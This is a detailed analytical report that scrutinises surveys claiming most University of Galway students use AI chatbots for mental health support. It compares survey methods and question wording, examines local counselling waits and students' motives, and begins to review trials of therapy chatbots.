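| US study of ages 12 to 21, reported by Psychiatric News | Young people, including 147 aged 18 to 21 | Nationally representative sample | AI advice when sad, angry or nervous | About one in eight; a little over a fifth at ages 18 to 21 (calculated) |
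| Bernaerts and colleagues | 181 psychology students in Belgium | Course credit | Any experience of chatbots for mental health | 40%; 13% at least monthly |
| Daswani and colleagues | 392 regular AI users at a Canadian university | Online survey with a prize draw | ChatGPT or similar for mental health support, ever | 66% |

Bernaerts and colleagues cite a review in which estimates of the share of AI users who use AI for mental health ranged from 3% to 70%. The review's best estimate was 27%. They also note that researchers have no agreed definition of mental health support, which explains much of the range.

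### The link between distress and use

Students in distress used AI for support more than other students did at Bath, in Liu's study and in Cibyl's survey. In Cibyl's survey, use was highest among people with low mental health and those with no friends or poor friendships. Sandle reports the same pattern for vulnerable adolescents in England. The association is probably real, because the surveys agree even though they recruited people in different ways and asked different questions. A university can act on it without knowing the cause, because it means that students who use AI for support are more likely than others to need help.

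It is much harder to tell whether the distress or the chatbot use comes first. The obvious explanation is that students look for help when they feel bad. But a student who talks to a chatbot until three in the morning may sleep less, see friends less and feel worse as a result. Loneliness could also cause both the distress and the chatbot use, without either causing the other. A survey that questions each student only once would produce the same percentages in all three cases.

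It is even unclear whether students' distress came before or after their AI use. Bath's question about AI covered six months, whereas wellbeing questionnaires typically cover the past week or two. A student who felt terrible in March, used ChatGPT and recovered by May would appear in a May survey as a user with good wellbeing, while one who first tried it out of curiosity and later became depressed would appear as a distressed user.

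Researchers can learn more about whether distress leads to AI use, or the reverse, by surveying the same people twice. They test whether distress in the first survey predicts AI use in the second, after accounting for initial AI use, and whether initial AI use predicts later distress, after accounting for initial distress. *Artificial intelligence use patterns, attitudes, and psychological distress among medical students* (Sari, İmrek and Tufan, 2026) cites a study of adolescents that used this method. It found that mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems.

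That is some evidence that distress comes first. But it is about dependence among adolescents, and most of the students in the surveys above are adults who use AI for support only occasionally. A two-round study can also miss harm that happens quickly or affects only a small minority.

Sari and colleagues' own survey covered AI use in general. They invited all 1,275 students at a Turkish medical school, and 249 took part. Half used AI daily, but the survey found no stable evidence that frequent users were more distressed. About 96% of the students used AI, and most used it for coursework, so knowing that a student uses AI reveals little about whether they are struggling.

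How people come to answer a survey can also create or exaggerate an association. Suppose a university has 10,000 students, of whom 3,000 are distressed, and a quarter of both the distressed students and the others use AI for support. A survey titled "AI and your mental health" might appeal most to distressed students who use AI. If 20% of the 750 distressed users answered it, compared with 10% of everyone else, the respondents would include 150 distressed users and 225 distressed non-users. The survey would then find that 40% of distressed students use AI for support, against 25% of the others. That gap is about as large as the one at Bath, even though distressed students at this university are no more likely than others to use AI. This probably does not explain every survey's results, since Healthy Minds is a general mental health survey that did not recruit people to talk about AI, but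 it is a good reason not to take the exact size of the gap too seriously.

The association also does not show that distressed students are using AI in place of professional care. *Use of AI for Health Purposes and Its Association with Anxiety*, which analysed the 2023–24 Healthy Minds data, found that more anxious students were more likely both to use AI for health purposes and to see mental health professionals. Among students who used AI for health, the more anxious were also more likely to be getting professional help. In the Belgian sample, 42 of the 73 users were or had been in psychological treatment, and 35 of those 42 had not told their therapist about the chatbot.

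The Youth Endowment Fund's researchers, by contrast, concluded that teenagers who are not getting in-person professional help use online mental health resources disproportionately, NTD reports. Both findings could be true. Anxious people may seek every kind of help they can get, while those who can't get an appointment rely more on what is online. For a university, this means that some students who confide in a chatbot are already seeing its counsellors, who could find out by asking.

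### What could separate these results from Galway's

The gap between Bath's 25% and Galway's almost 60% is large. If the true share were the same at both universities, users would have to be about four times as overrepresented among Galway's respondents as among Bath's. An open link with "AI" and "mental health" in the invitation might cause that, but it would be an extreme case.

Smaller differences could together produce the same gap. The Belgian survey, which counted any experience at all, found 40%. If the true "ever" figure at Galway were also 40%, and users were twice as likely as non-users to answer SIN's survey, the result would be 57%. This scenario is plausible and does not require Galway's students to behave differently from students elsewhere.

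The choice of base probably matters less. Nearly all students now use AI, so calculating Bath's figure from AI users alone would raise it only from 25% to about 26%. The base would matter much more if SIN's survey had included only regular users, as the British Columbia survey did.

SIN could settle the questions about wording, recall period and base by publishing its questionnaire and the number of people who gave each answer. If the question was "Have you ever used AI for anything to do with your mental health?", Bath's result would be no reason to doubt Galway's, because the two surveys would have measured different things. A result of almost 60% would be far more surprising if the question was about emotional support in the past six months.

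The number of students who use AI for mental health support among those who didn't answer the Galway survey is unknown. Publishing the questionnaire would not reveal it, and neither would comparisons with Bath, Belgium or British Columbia, because those surveys also lack answers from students who didn't respond. It is also hard to test whether use has grown, because nobody has asked comparable samples of students the same question in successive years. Liu's data are from 2024–25, and the Belgian researchers collected theirs between October 2025 and March 2026, so both sets of data are older than SIN's report.

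Galway's students may also really use AI for support more than students elsewhere. AXA's figure of 61% for people in Ireland generally would fit that, if its survey is sound. Surveys in other countries can't rule it out, because they show only what is usual in those places. The Bath researchers are now running a study across several UK universities, which should show how much campuses can differ when students are all asked the same question. If the results all fall between, say, 20% and 30%, a true figure of 60% at Galway for the same question and period would be hard to believe.

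## Surveys of the wider public that report about half or more

Galway's figure is higher than those from most student surveys, but several surveys of the wider public have produced similar ones. The two that cover Ireland asked broad questions and got 61% and 62%, which makes it believable that SIN's survey got almost 60%. They are much weaker evidence that most students go to AI for emotional support, because both also counted milder uses.

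### AXA's survey of adults

The 61% for Ireland that Kitson reported comes from the AXA Mind Health Report 2026. According to AXA's *Mental health* (2026), the research company Ipsos surveyed 19,000 adults aged 18 to 75 in 18 countries between 12 January and 16 February 2026. Across all the countries, 61% said they already used AI for mental health matters, the same as in Ireland. Ipsos' *AXA Mind Health Report 2026* (2026) gives the international figure as 63%.

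AXA's and Laya's summaries give neither the exact question nor the number of Irish respondents. If Ipsos divided the 19,000 respondents equally between countries, about 1,050 people in Ireland answered, and the margin of error from chance alone would be about ±3 points. The period the question covered is also unclear. According to laya healthcare's *Mind Health Hub*, 61% of people had used AI for mental health support "in the past year", whereas Ipsos says "already used", which could mean at any time.

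ASIS International's *Flourishing, Languishing, or Struggling?* includes a more useful figure from the same report. Only 21% of respondents across the 18 countries use AI regularly for their mental health, about a third of the 61% who have used it at all. AXA's press release leads with the 61% and doesn't mention regular use. If the same share of Galway's users were regular users, they would make up about 20% of its students, or 4,000 people.

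Laya contrasts the 61% with the 45% of people in Ireland who had seen a professional about their mental health in the previous year. This doesn't show that people are choosing AI over professionals, because the two figures add up to 106%, so at least 6% of respondents must have done both, and the overlap could be far larger. Typing one question into ChatGPT also takes much less effort than going to an appointment. The 45% seems high, given that only 35% of the same respondents said they had depression, anxiety or another serious mental health condition. Either the question covered things like mentioning poor sleep to a GP, or the survey reached unusually many people who seek help.

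Neither company has published an Irish figure for AI use at ages 18 to 24. Such a figure would be based on perhaps 115 people, with a margin of error of about ±9 points. It would probably be above 61%, since Daily Tribune's *More Filipinos turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that use in the Philippines was highest among people aged 18 to 34 and those with a mental health condition. In Ireland, nearly half of 18- to 24-year-olds reported having such a condition, according to Kitson. If young people in Ireland use AI more than older adults, a survey of students should have found a higher rate than AXA's survey of all adults, and the near match between 60% and 61% is partly a coincidence.

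Iraola Iribarren reports in *More than 60% people use AI for mental health support* that 45% of users across the 18 countries were dissatisfied with the AI's advice. Kitson reports that 42% of Irish users almost always followed the AI's guidance without question, 39% had felt uneasy or concerned after using it, and a third said it had led to harmful behaviour.

Laya healthcare has described that last result both as 33% of AI users in Ireland (in *Your 24/7 Mental Wellbeing Support*) and as one in three people in Ireland (on the Mind Health Hub). Since 61% had used AI, a third of users is only about 20% of people. Even that is hard to believe, because it would mean that AI had led one adult in five to do something harmful. Respondents may have defined harm loosely, or some may have ticked "yes" without much thought. If some did answer carelessly, that probably raised the 61% as well.

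AXA and Laya both sell health insurance, and Laya promotes its own round-the-clock counselling service on the pages where it presents these results. A finding that most people ask AI for help, and that this often goes badly, is good publicity for a service staffed by counsellors, so the companies have a reason to put the largest number in the headline. This is not evidence of a problem with the data Ipsos collected.

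### The survey of young people in four countries

A survey of people aged 11 to 25 is a closer comparison for Galway. CNIL, the French data protection authority, commissioned it with Groupe VYV, which the Council of Europe's *Evaluating the ethical and human rights implications of chatbots* (2026) describes as a nonprofit health insurance and healthcare group. The full results are in Ipsos BVA's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (2026). Between 9 and 26 January 2026, Ipsos BVA questioned 800 young people in Ireland and 1,000 each in France, Germany and Sweden. It drew them from its online panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys, with quotas for sex, age and region.

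Among all the young people surveyed, including those who never use AI, 62% in Ireland used AI for intimate or personal matters, compared with 63% in Germany, 54% in Sweden and 48% in France.

Ipsos also asked how easy respondents found it to talk about their problems with various people and with AI tools. In Ireland, 57% found AI easy to talk to. This question measures attitudes, and someone can answer "easy" without ever having talked to AI about a problem. The 62% is therefore the better figure for a student newspaper or a union to quote from this survey.

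Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) reports that 51% of all 3,800 respondents found AI easy to talk to, but that result covers only the 1,000 in France. The article's figure of "nearly one in two" for young Europeans who had discussed personal matters with AI also matches the French result of 48%, while pooling the four samples gives about 56%.

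Figures that include 11-year-olds are an imperfect guide to university students, because age made a large difference in the French results. Use for personal matters was 35% at ages 11 to 12 and 61% at ages 23 to 25. Among French students in higher education it was 55%, seven points above the French average. If the pattern is similar in Ireland, the figure for Irish students would be somewhat higher than 62%, and SIN's result would look ordinary for this kind of question.

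### Surveys in the United States and Britain

George Mason University's *New survey explores the promise and peril of using AI* (2025) reports that 53.6% of 507 US adults used AI to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, and that 15%, apparently of all respondents, did so daily. Among those aged 25 to 34, 80% used AI this way, and nearly a third of the age group did so daily. About 90 respondents would have been that age, so the 80% has a margin of error of at least ±8 points.

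The university's contractor recruited these people in early December 2025 through a marketplace of online suppliers, using email invitations and mobile apps, and they answered in a chat-style interface. This is a bigger worry, because someone who is happy to tell a survey program about their stress in a chat window is probably more willing than most to tell ChatGPT. The contractor balanced the sample by gender, age, ethnicity and region, but that would not correct for this difference.

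Other American figures are much lower. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, cites a preliminary survey in which about 24% of US adults had used AI for mental health support. In November 2025, a month before the George Mason survey, RAND researchers and their colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. According to Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026), 19.2% had used chatbots for mental health advice.

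In Britain, BACP, the professional association for counsellors and psychotherapists, surveyed 5,058 people aged 16 and over from the polling company YouGov's online panel. It asked a narrower question, whether they had used AI instead of reaching out to a real person about their mental health. Among those aged 16 to 24, 46% had. Nearly a third had used it instead of talking to a friend, and a fifth instead of speaking to a therapist.

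The 46% is lower than the Irish figures, but it counts only people who used AI in place of a person. Someone who asks a chatbot about panic attacks and also tells a friend would not be included, so the share of young people in Britain who use AI for their mental health in any way should be higher than 46%, well above the 25% at Bath. But respondents may not have read the question so literally. Someone who asked ChatGPT about their anxiety might tick "instead of a friend" without having seriously considered calling one. BACP, whose members are therapists, also has a stake in the subject.

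The study by Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues, the source of Gawel's figure of nearly a third of AI users, found a lower share. Among users with severe psychological distress, who had the most reason to ask, the share was almost half. That is still below AXA's figure for ordinary adults in Ireland, even though everyone in this group already used AI.

| Survey | Who answered | Date | What the survey counted | Result |
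|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA, Ireland | Adults aged 18 to 75, probably about 1,050 | January–February 2026 | AI for mental health advice or support | 61% |
| Ipsos BVA, Ireland | 800 people aged 11 to 25 | January 2026 | AI for intimate or personal matters | 62% |
| George Mason University | 507 US adults | December 2025 | AI to help manage stress, anxiety or other needs | 53.6% |
| BACP | People aged 16 to 24 in a British sample of 5,058 | February–March 2026 | AI instead of a real person | 46% |
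| Hadar Shoval and colleagues, reported by Gawel | Adults who use generative AI | Reported in November 2026 | Emotional support, coping advice or other help | Nearly a third |
| RAND and others, reported by Click2Houston | 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 | November 2025 | Chatbots for mental health advice | 19.2% |

### Why the results differ

Broad wording is the best-supported explanation for these high figures. The French part of the Ipsos BVA survey listed four personal uses of AI: 35% of respondents asked it for advice when stressed, 33% about problems with people close to them, 32% when they felt sad, angry or mentally unwell, and 26% about handling conflicts. In total, 48% said yes to at least one. The same answers therefore give 32% if the headline is about low mood and 48% if it is about personal matters in general. In Ireland, none of the four uses was above 45%, but the combined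 figure was 62%, which would include a student who had asked AI only about an argument with a flatmate.

The result also changed with the form of the question. Ipsos asked the French AI users how often they talked to AI about their personal lives or sought its advice, and 34% answered "never". The other 66% are 57% of all the young people surveyed in France, nine points more than the 48% from the list. A scale that includes "less often than once a month" probably counts people who would not have ticked a box.

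AXA's question seems to have been at least as broad. According to its *Mental Health Report* (2026), 55% of respondents in Switzerland said they used AI for mental health matters at least occasionally. The most common purposes were learning about their own mental health (37%) and finding out how to help other people with theirs (36%). A student who asks ChatGPT what to say to a grieving friend has used AI for a mental health matter, but few people would call that turning to AI for support.

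Surveys that ask narrower questions report much lower figures. CRÉDOC, a French research centre on living conditions, asked about what it calls emotional or relational AI. Even among people with four or five complaints such as insomnia, nervousness and depression, only 17% used it, compared with 6% of people with none. CRÉDOC's respondents were not all young, so age explains some of the gap between these figures and 48%, but probably not most of it.

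Online panels probably raise the figures too, though it is harder to say by how much. The best available test compares RAND's November 2025 survey, which found 19% in a carefully drawn American sample, with a French online panel that found 32% two months later in an overlapping age group. This comparison assumes that RAND kept the wording of its earlier survey, which asked about feeling sad, angry or nervous and was close to the French item on low mood. The panel could account for much of the gap, but so could the older French respondents or a real difference between the countries.

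AXA's Irish result also looks too high beside the Central Statistics Office's 2025 figure of 66% for students who had recently used generative AI for any purpose. Adults up to 75 presumably used it less than students did. 61% of them could have used it for their mental health by early 2026 only if nearly every AI user in the country had done so, AI use had grown very quickly, or many people had tried it only once, long before. An online sample with too many keen AI users would explain the result more easily. AXA's release does not describe how Ipsos recruited people, but if it used the same panel as for the survey of young people, the 61% and the 62% could share the same error. Even if it used a different panel, the two figures are not fully independent, because the same company collected them within weeks of each other.

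YouGov's panel also consists of people who signed up online, so it may have some of the same problem. Bogus respondents are another risk in surveys like George Mason's, especially for the high figures among young adults.

AXA, Ipsos BVA and George Mason all give their figures as shares of everyone who answered, so the high figures don't come from counting only AI users. Counting only users would widen the disagreement. In Ireland, 89% of the young people surveyed used AI, so the 62% would be about 70% of users, compared with nearly a third in Hadar Shoval's study.

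There is good evidence that use has grown. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* gives RAND's earlier result of about one in eight as 13.1% of 1,058 young people. The rise to 19.2% is about six points, and chance alone would rarely produce more than about three. Half of those RAND contacted for the earlier survey responded, a far higher rate than in any of the student surveys.

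That growth matters for Galway because SIN's report is more recent than most data from other countries. Among Americans aged 18 to 21, the earlier figure was 22.2%. If their use grew in the same proportion as everyone else's, it reached about a third by November 2025, and another rise of that size by September 2026 would take it to nearly half. This is a rough projection from only 147 people, and growth may well have slowed. But it means a student survey from 2024 or early 2025 is a poor guide to what SIN should have found.

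RAND, George Mason, Ipsos and BACP all collected their data on the wider public between November 2025 and March 2026, but their results range from 19% to 62%, so growth in use over time can't explain why they disagree.

Countries seem to differ. AXA's survey, which presumably used the same question everywhere, found 61% in Ireland and 46% in the UK, according to AXA UK's *AXA Mind Health Report finds the UK ranks as having the worst*. Laya says people in Ireland are the most likely in Europe to use AI for this purpose. In the survey of young people, Ireland was 14 points above France and about level with Germany. A panel that attracts AI enthusiasts would raise the figure in every country, so it would not by itself put Ireland ahead, although Ipsos may recruit differently in different countries.

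AXA Global Healthcare (2026) suggests that people use AI more where cost is a bigger barrier to care. In the Philippines, 49% of people with a mental health concern who had not seen a professional said cost had stopped them, and 71% of respondents used AI. But Turkey, which AXA lists among the three countries where AI use is most widespread, had one of the survey's lowest shares naming cost, at 17%. The 18 countries also differ in age, income and internet use, so the pattern is not strong evidence that cost leads people to use AI.

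The difference between Ireland and the UK is the most relevant to Galway, because the best student survey to compare it with is Bath's. In AXA's results, the odds of using AI were about 1.8 times as high in Ireland as in the UK. Applying that odds ratio to Bath's 25% gives about 38%. An Irish university could therefore be well above Bath even if its survey were sound, but the remaining gap of about 20 points between 38% and Galway's figure would need another explanation, most likely a broader question or a sample with too many AI users.

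## Why students in Galway might ask a chatbot

Explanations of why people turn to AI for mental health support usually start with gaps in care: people can't afford help, wait too long for it or are ashamed to ask. Ireland has all of these problems, but the University of Galway offers free counselling, typically within two weeks. If the true figure is anywhere near 60%, gaps in care probably explain only a minority of users, and convenience would account for such high use much better.

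The Irish surveys below did not ask students why they had used a chatbot, so the evidence for every explanation is indirect. The only first-hand reasons come from two users in a newspaper feature, which does not identify either as a student. The other reasons come from therapists and academics.

### Need

The most useful recent figures on students' mental health in Ireland come from a survey of 904 third-level students across the island, which AMLÉ ran with Ulster University in autumn 2025. The Gambling Regulatory Authority of Ireland funded the survey, which also covered gambling and drug use. Women made up 60% of respondents.

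The survey measured wellbeing with the short Warwick-Edinburgh scale, on which people rate seven positive statements, such as feeling useful or relaxed, and score between 7 and 35. Most of the other questions asked how often something had happened or how far students agreed with a statement. These are the main results, from the summary by Murray and colleagues and the question-by-question report by Aontas na Mac Léinn in Éirinn:

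| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average wellbeing score (7 to 35) | 22.58 |
| Difficulties with mental health often or all the time, past 12 months | 42.8% |
| Difficulties often or always affected their studies | 34.9% |
| Difficulties often or always made them consider dropping out | 14.3% |
| Had ever had a formal diagnosis of a mental illness | 30.6% |
| Lonely often or all the time | 26.6% |
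| Had nobody to talk to about personal or emotional difficulties | 22% |
| Had used on-campus counselling since starting college | 17.6% |
| Would attend counselling if struggling | 52.5% |

Murray and colleagues call the average wellbeing score "fairly high", while 42.8% of respondents had frequent difficulties. These findings can both be true because the wellbeing scale covered the past two weeks and the question about difficulties covered a year. "Difficulties" could also mean a bad exam season as well as an illness.

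AMLÉ's published results show that many students need help, but they contain nothing about AI, so they don't show whether those students ask a chatbot. Need alone also can't explain the 60%. If Galway's students resemble AMLÉ's respondents, 17 points would remain unexplained even if every student with frequent difficulties used AI for support. Their actual contribution is probably much smaller. If they used AI at the same rate as Bath's students with very low wellbeing, they would account for only about 15 of the 60 points.

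Growing need might still explain some of the growth in AI use. The Irish Times' *Demand for youth mental health services accelerating at ‘unprecedented pace’* (2026) reports that the youth mental health charity Jigsaw received more than 11,000 referrals in 2025, 23% more than the year before. By October 2026, Jigsaw was reporting a further rise of almost 40%, and it had provided 29,004 direct clinical contacts in the first half of the year, according to The Irish Times' *Youth mental health charity sees almost 40% rise in referrals* (2026). But a referral is a step towards seeing a human professional, so young people are still turning to services like Jigsaw, whatever they ask chatbots.

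### Cost

Mental Health Ireland, a charity, surveys adults every year. *Cost blocks mental health support* (Conlon, 2026) reports that 44% of people aged 25 to 34 named cost as an obstacle to looking after their mental health, compared with 12% of those aged 65 and over. Across all ages the figure was 31%, up from 26% in 2025. People most often said that affordable support would make it easier to ask for help.

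The survey had 1,000 participants in 2025 (Gomes, 2025, *1 in 5 of Us Aren’t Sure How to Improve Our Mental*). If the 2026 sample was about the same size, the rise from 26% to 31% is slightly more than chance would usually produce. The 44% would come from perhaps 150 people, with a margin of error of about ±8 points.

Most undergraduates are younger than 25, so that age group fits postgraduates better. "Looking after their mental health" also covers much more than therapy. In Mental Health Ireland's *Survey findings & key takeouts* (2025), 57.5% of people regularly exercised for their mental health and only 11.6% used counselling or therapy, so some of those who named cost may have been thinking of other expenses, such as a gym membership.

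Conlon reports the same 11.6% for therapy in 2026. If many adults were replacing therapists with chatbots, that figure should have fallen, unless new clients took the place of those who left.

In the Irish Times feature about using AI for therapy, Heike Schmidt-Felzmann finds it understandable that people in Ireland who can't afford private therapy turn to ChatGPT. She is an associate professor at the University of Galway who researches the ethics of AI, and also practises as a cognitive behavioural therapist. State insurance makes therapy widely accessible in her native Germany, and she was "quite shocked" by how difficult things are in Ireland for those who can't pay privately.

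Cost is a good explanation for chatbot use in Ireland generally, but a weaker one for Galway's students, because the university's counselling is free. It can't explain why a student tries ChatGPT before a counsellor, unless the student doesn't know that. It better explains why students might turn to a chatbot after their free sessions run out, when those who need months of therapy may have to pay for it.

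Money problems can also cause the distress. Two-thirds of Mental Health Ireland's respondents named managing money as a source of stress, more than named anything else. The Irish Times' *‘Worrying amount of anxiety’* (2026) covers another survey, by St Patrick's Mental Health Services, that identified living costs as a key strain. A student who is short of money might ask a chatbot how to stop panicking about the rent even if therapy were cheaper.

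### Waiting for a counsellor

Galway's counselling service is open to every registered student, in person or online. According to the University of Galway's *About Us* page, it supports around 10% of students each year, or about 2,000 people. A student emails the service, fills in registration forms and joins a waiting list. The service typically offers an appointment within two weeks. Sessions last 50 minutes, and the first is an assessment. Anyone in crisis can get an appointment the same day.

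The University of Galway's *FAQs* give a target wait for counselling of 10 working days and warn that waits can be longer at peak times. According to the university's *One-to-One Counselling* page, students can typically have up to four sessions per semester, so someone who goes every week will use them up in about a month. The *Terms and Conditions* allow more than one set of sessions per semester only in exceptional circumstances. Under the same terms, if a student does not reply to an appointment offer within 24 hours, the service assumes that they no longer want counselling, and this rule may catch out the students who are struggling most.

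None of these pages gives the number of counsellors. In slides from about 2024, the University of Galway says many counsellors in higher education are on short-term or specific-purpose contracts, and lists this as a challenge. Gaps between contracts would lengthen waits, but the slides give no figures for Galway.

*Campus Counselling Waitlist*, an article in University College Dublin's student newspaper University Observer, reports that the average wait for counselling there was 24.94 working days in 2024–25. That is about two and a half times the average Galway aims for, although Galway's actual average may differ from its target. A planned national counselling database could make such comparisons fairer.

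The detailed figures for Galway are several years old. Kenny (2019) reports in the SIN article *Majority of those attending student counselling are female* that the service counselled 1,427 students in 2017–18 and that the wait for ongoing counselling averaged 17.7 days. According to the service's annual report, demand had exceeded capacity, especially in the six weeks before exams. The report recommended a "major reconsideration" of the service's size. If the current 10% is accurate, the service now sees about 40% more students than it did then.

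The older figure of 17.7 days is a measured wait for ongoing counselling, while the current figure of 14 days is the typical time until a first appointment, so comparing them doesn't show that waits have fallen. The pressure before exams has probably not gone away, since the university still warns about peak times.

Even so, the waiting list is far too short to hold many of the 12,000 students who supposedly use AI for support. The average number of people in a queue equals the rate at which they join it multiplied by how long they wait. If 2,000 students a year each wait two weeks, then

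2,000 × 2/52 = 77

are waiting at any one time. Squeezing all the demand into 30 weeks of term raises that to 133. And if every student who saw a counsellor during the year had used a chatbot while waiting, they would make up only a sixth of the 12,000.

Waiting could matter more than this if some students don't apply at all because they expect a long wait. AMLÉ's results don't show whether this happens, but they suggest that ignorance of the services is not the main problem. Across the island, 83.6% of students knew that their campus had mental health services and 74.1% knew how to access them. About a quarter said they would not attend counselling even if they were struggling, and it seems unlikely that the waiting list was the reason for all of them.

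### Stigma

The AMLÉ survey gives some support to stigma as an explanation. Besides the 30.5% who would be embarrassed to get help, 36.9% were afraid of experiencing mental health problems because of how people might treat them. Only 7.8% thought needing help was a sign of weakness, so many students apparently don't look down on people who need help but worry that others do. A chatbot would suit someone with that worry because no one they know has to find out.

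Young adults in Mental Health Ireland's survey were also less open about their mental health than older ones. Although 81% of all respondents were open to talking about their own mental health, only 39% of those aged 18 to 24 called themselves "very open", compared with 63% of those aged 55 to 64.

Some users in the Irish Times feature feel safer telling a machine than a person about things like their sexuality or a family estrangement. Jessica, whose name the newspaper changed, had a newborn and had just learned that her estranged father was dying. He did not want visitors, but her friends and family told her to go anyway. She was not comfortable discussing the estrangement widely, so she wrote about it to ChatGPT.

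There are two problems with stigma as an explanation. Half of AMLÉ's respondents (50.6%) disagreed that they would be embarrassed to get help, so it can't apply to most students. Stigma also seems to be falling. St Patrick's reported a "noticeable increase" in people seeking support as stigma lessens, according to the Irish Times. If stigma is falling while AI use is rising, it can't be driving the rise, though it may still influence which students use AI.

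A wish to spare other people can also be mistaken for shame. Schmidt-Felzmann points out that some people want to work through their feelings without burdening anyone else. Kate, a Dublin professional in her 40s who was being bullied by a colleague, told the newspaper that ChatGPT saved her from coming home and "bombarding" her husband. She also told her therapist how she had handled the situation, so she doesn't seem to have been hiding her problems. A student who has already complained to a flatmate three times this week might turn to a chatbot for the same reason.

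Schmidt-Felzmann adds that people from ethnic minorities and neurodivergent people often find therapy alienating, partly because therapists in Ireland are "nearly all white, female, and middle-class". That could well apply to some of Galway's students. The only evidence from the university's own service is old and suggests otherwise. In 2017–18, students who had entered through non-traditional pathways were 22% of the student population but 43% of the service's clients, so they were not avoiding it. However, that category is based on how students got into university and is only weak evidence about ethnicity.

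### Convenience

The counselling office is open 35 hours a week, with additional appointments on two evenings during term. ChatGPT is available at any hour, so a student who can't sleep at two in the morning can describe the problem immediately, without a registration form, and stop when they feel like it.

Convenience, unlike the other reasons, explains why students who are coping reasonably well would use AI for support. A student who already has a chatbot open for an essay can turn to it without having a diagnosis or having tried and failed to get an appointment. This fits Liu's finding about students who use AI for other things.

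Users also mention availability. Jessica, whose words gave the feature its headline, said of ChatGPT, "It's just there on your phone." She had spent years in therapy, but her therapist was unavailable at the time, and her worst moments came late at night.

Being available at night can't be the whole attraction of a chatbot, because other free services are too. The Samaritans answer the phone at any hour. The university's slides also list 50808, a text line for people in any kind of crisis, and Togetherall, a moderated online community open to all students. A student who is merely fed up may feel that a crisis line is meant for someone else, and may not want a stranger to read about it on a forum. So a chatbot may appeal partly because it is easy to reach and spares students the embarrassment of telling another person.

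Both users also said they used ChatGPT to work out what they felt and how to say it. This reason appears in neither the usual list of gaps in care nor the feature's list of access, immediacy and stigma. Jessica said it separated her grief from her anger and hurt. Kate dictated long voice notes, asked ChatGPT to organise them, and ended up with three calm points to send to her employer. Neither mentioned the price of therapy or a waiting list.

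Two people a journalist chose to interview are weak evidence for a general claim, particularly about students. But the British students in Cibyl's survey most often said they used AI to find clarity or work out the steps in a difficult situation, which is close to what Jessica and Kate described. A student might prefer a chatbot for this even if a free counsellor were immediately available.

The professionals in the feature see gaps in care more readily than the users do. Orlagh Reid, a psychotherapist whose clients mention ChatGPT at least every second day, blames a health system in which people wait weeks to see a GP. But Reid meets only people who already have a therapist and treats the problems that the system leaves behind, so that explanation would naturally come to mind first. Reid also says that clients want to be informed and to speak up for themselves, which is closer to the users'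 accounts.

Convenience can explain why many students everywhere use AI, but not why SIN's figure for Galway is more than twice Bath's, since ChatGPT is just as convenient in Bath.

### Friends first, and chatbots as well

Research published in July 2026 seems at first to contradict a figure of almost 60%. The University of Galway and Ulster University produced a policy brief on digital mental health support for young people. University of Galway's *Cross-border research calls for trusted, youth-centred digital mental health supports* (2026) reports that young people use digital tools mainly to steady their emotions in small ways rather than for therapy. They want distraction, positivity and short check-ins, and have little interest in long programmes or clinical content. The same day, The Irish Times' *Young people rely on friends and family over online mental health resources* (2026) reported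 survey findings that young people relied mainly on friends for mental health support, followed by parents and youth workers.

The brief presents evidence from a discussion event with young people, policymakers, practitioners, researchers and youth organisations, so its conclusion about light use is a judgement and has no percentage. *Atlantic Futures Research Stream 4* (2025), from the university's Health Promotion Research Centre, describes how the project behind the brief, Atlantic Futures, also ran an online survey in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by creative workshops. The project paid particular attention to marginalised young people.

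*Can Digital Technologies Support the Mental Health of Young People* (2024) describes the first 56 people to answer the survey. The survey was for 16- to 25-year-olds, and these respondents were 20 on average. Of the 56, 71% were women or girls, 32% were not in education and 34% were unemployed. The survey is probably the one the Irish Times reported. The high ranking of youth workers suggests that youth organisations helped find respondents, since few university students have a youth worker.

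So the sample differs from Galway's student body, and the answers are at least a year and a half older than SIN's report. RAND found that chatbot use grew among young Americans, so some of the Irish respondents have probably started using chatbots since they answered.

The findings would be compatible even without those differences, because relying mainly on friends does not rule out using AI as well. AMLÉ found that 78% of students have someone to talk to about personal or emotional difficulties. If that holds at Galway and 60% of students use AI for support, the two groups must overlap by at least

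60% + 78% − 100% = 38%

of all students. In other words, at least 63% of the AI users would have someone to talk to. Some of them may tell a friend about a break-up and then ask ChatGPT to help with the text message.

Light use can also produce a high percentage, as it did in the Belgian survey. A quick question about calming down before a presentation is the kind of short check-in the brief describes. The July research would conflict with SIN's figure only if the 60% referred to students who use AI as a therapist or as their main source of support.

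The gap may look wider than it is if students don't think of ChatGPT as a mental health technology. The Atlantic Futures survey asked about digital technologies for mental health support, which many people would take to mean meditation apps or helpline websites. A student who had asked ChatGPT about a panic attack the night before might still say they don't use such technologies.

According to the brief, young people were more likely to use tools recommended by organisations, adults or peers they trust, and they struggled to judge whether online platforms were credible and private. This is harder to reconcile with heavy AI use, since a general-purpose chatbot seems a strange choice for people with those concerns. Perhaps its convenience outweighs them, or perhaps the recommendation comes from friends, whom students already ask first.

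## Whether chatbots help or harm people in distress

The 60% figure measures how many students use AI for support, but not whether it helps them. Trials suggest that therapy chatbots reduce symptoms of depression over a few weeks. One small trial found a modest benefit from ChatGPT among adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. Nobody knows how often chatbots do serious damage, because these trials are far too small to detect a harm that affects one user in a thousand, which would be 12 people among 12,000 users at Galway.

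### Therapy chatbots

Researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States published the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot in March 2025. They gave 106 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder unlimited use of the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks, and put another 104 on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users' symptoms improved significantly and that they trusted the program about as much as they would a human professional.

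Therabot users with depression improved most. Landes's *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study* reports that their symptoms fell by 51%. That figure compares their symptoms before and after using Therabot, and some of them would have felt better a month later anyway. The comparison with people on the waiting list is better evidence, and Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that it also favoured Therabot for depression, anxiety and disordered eating.

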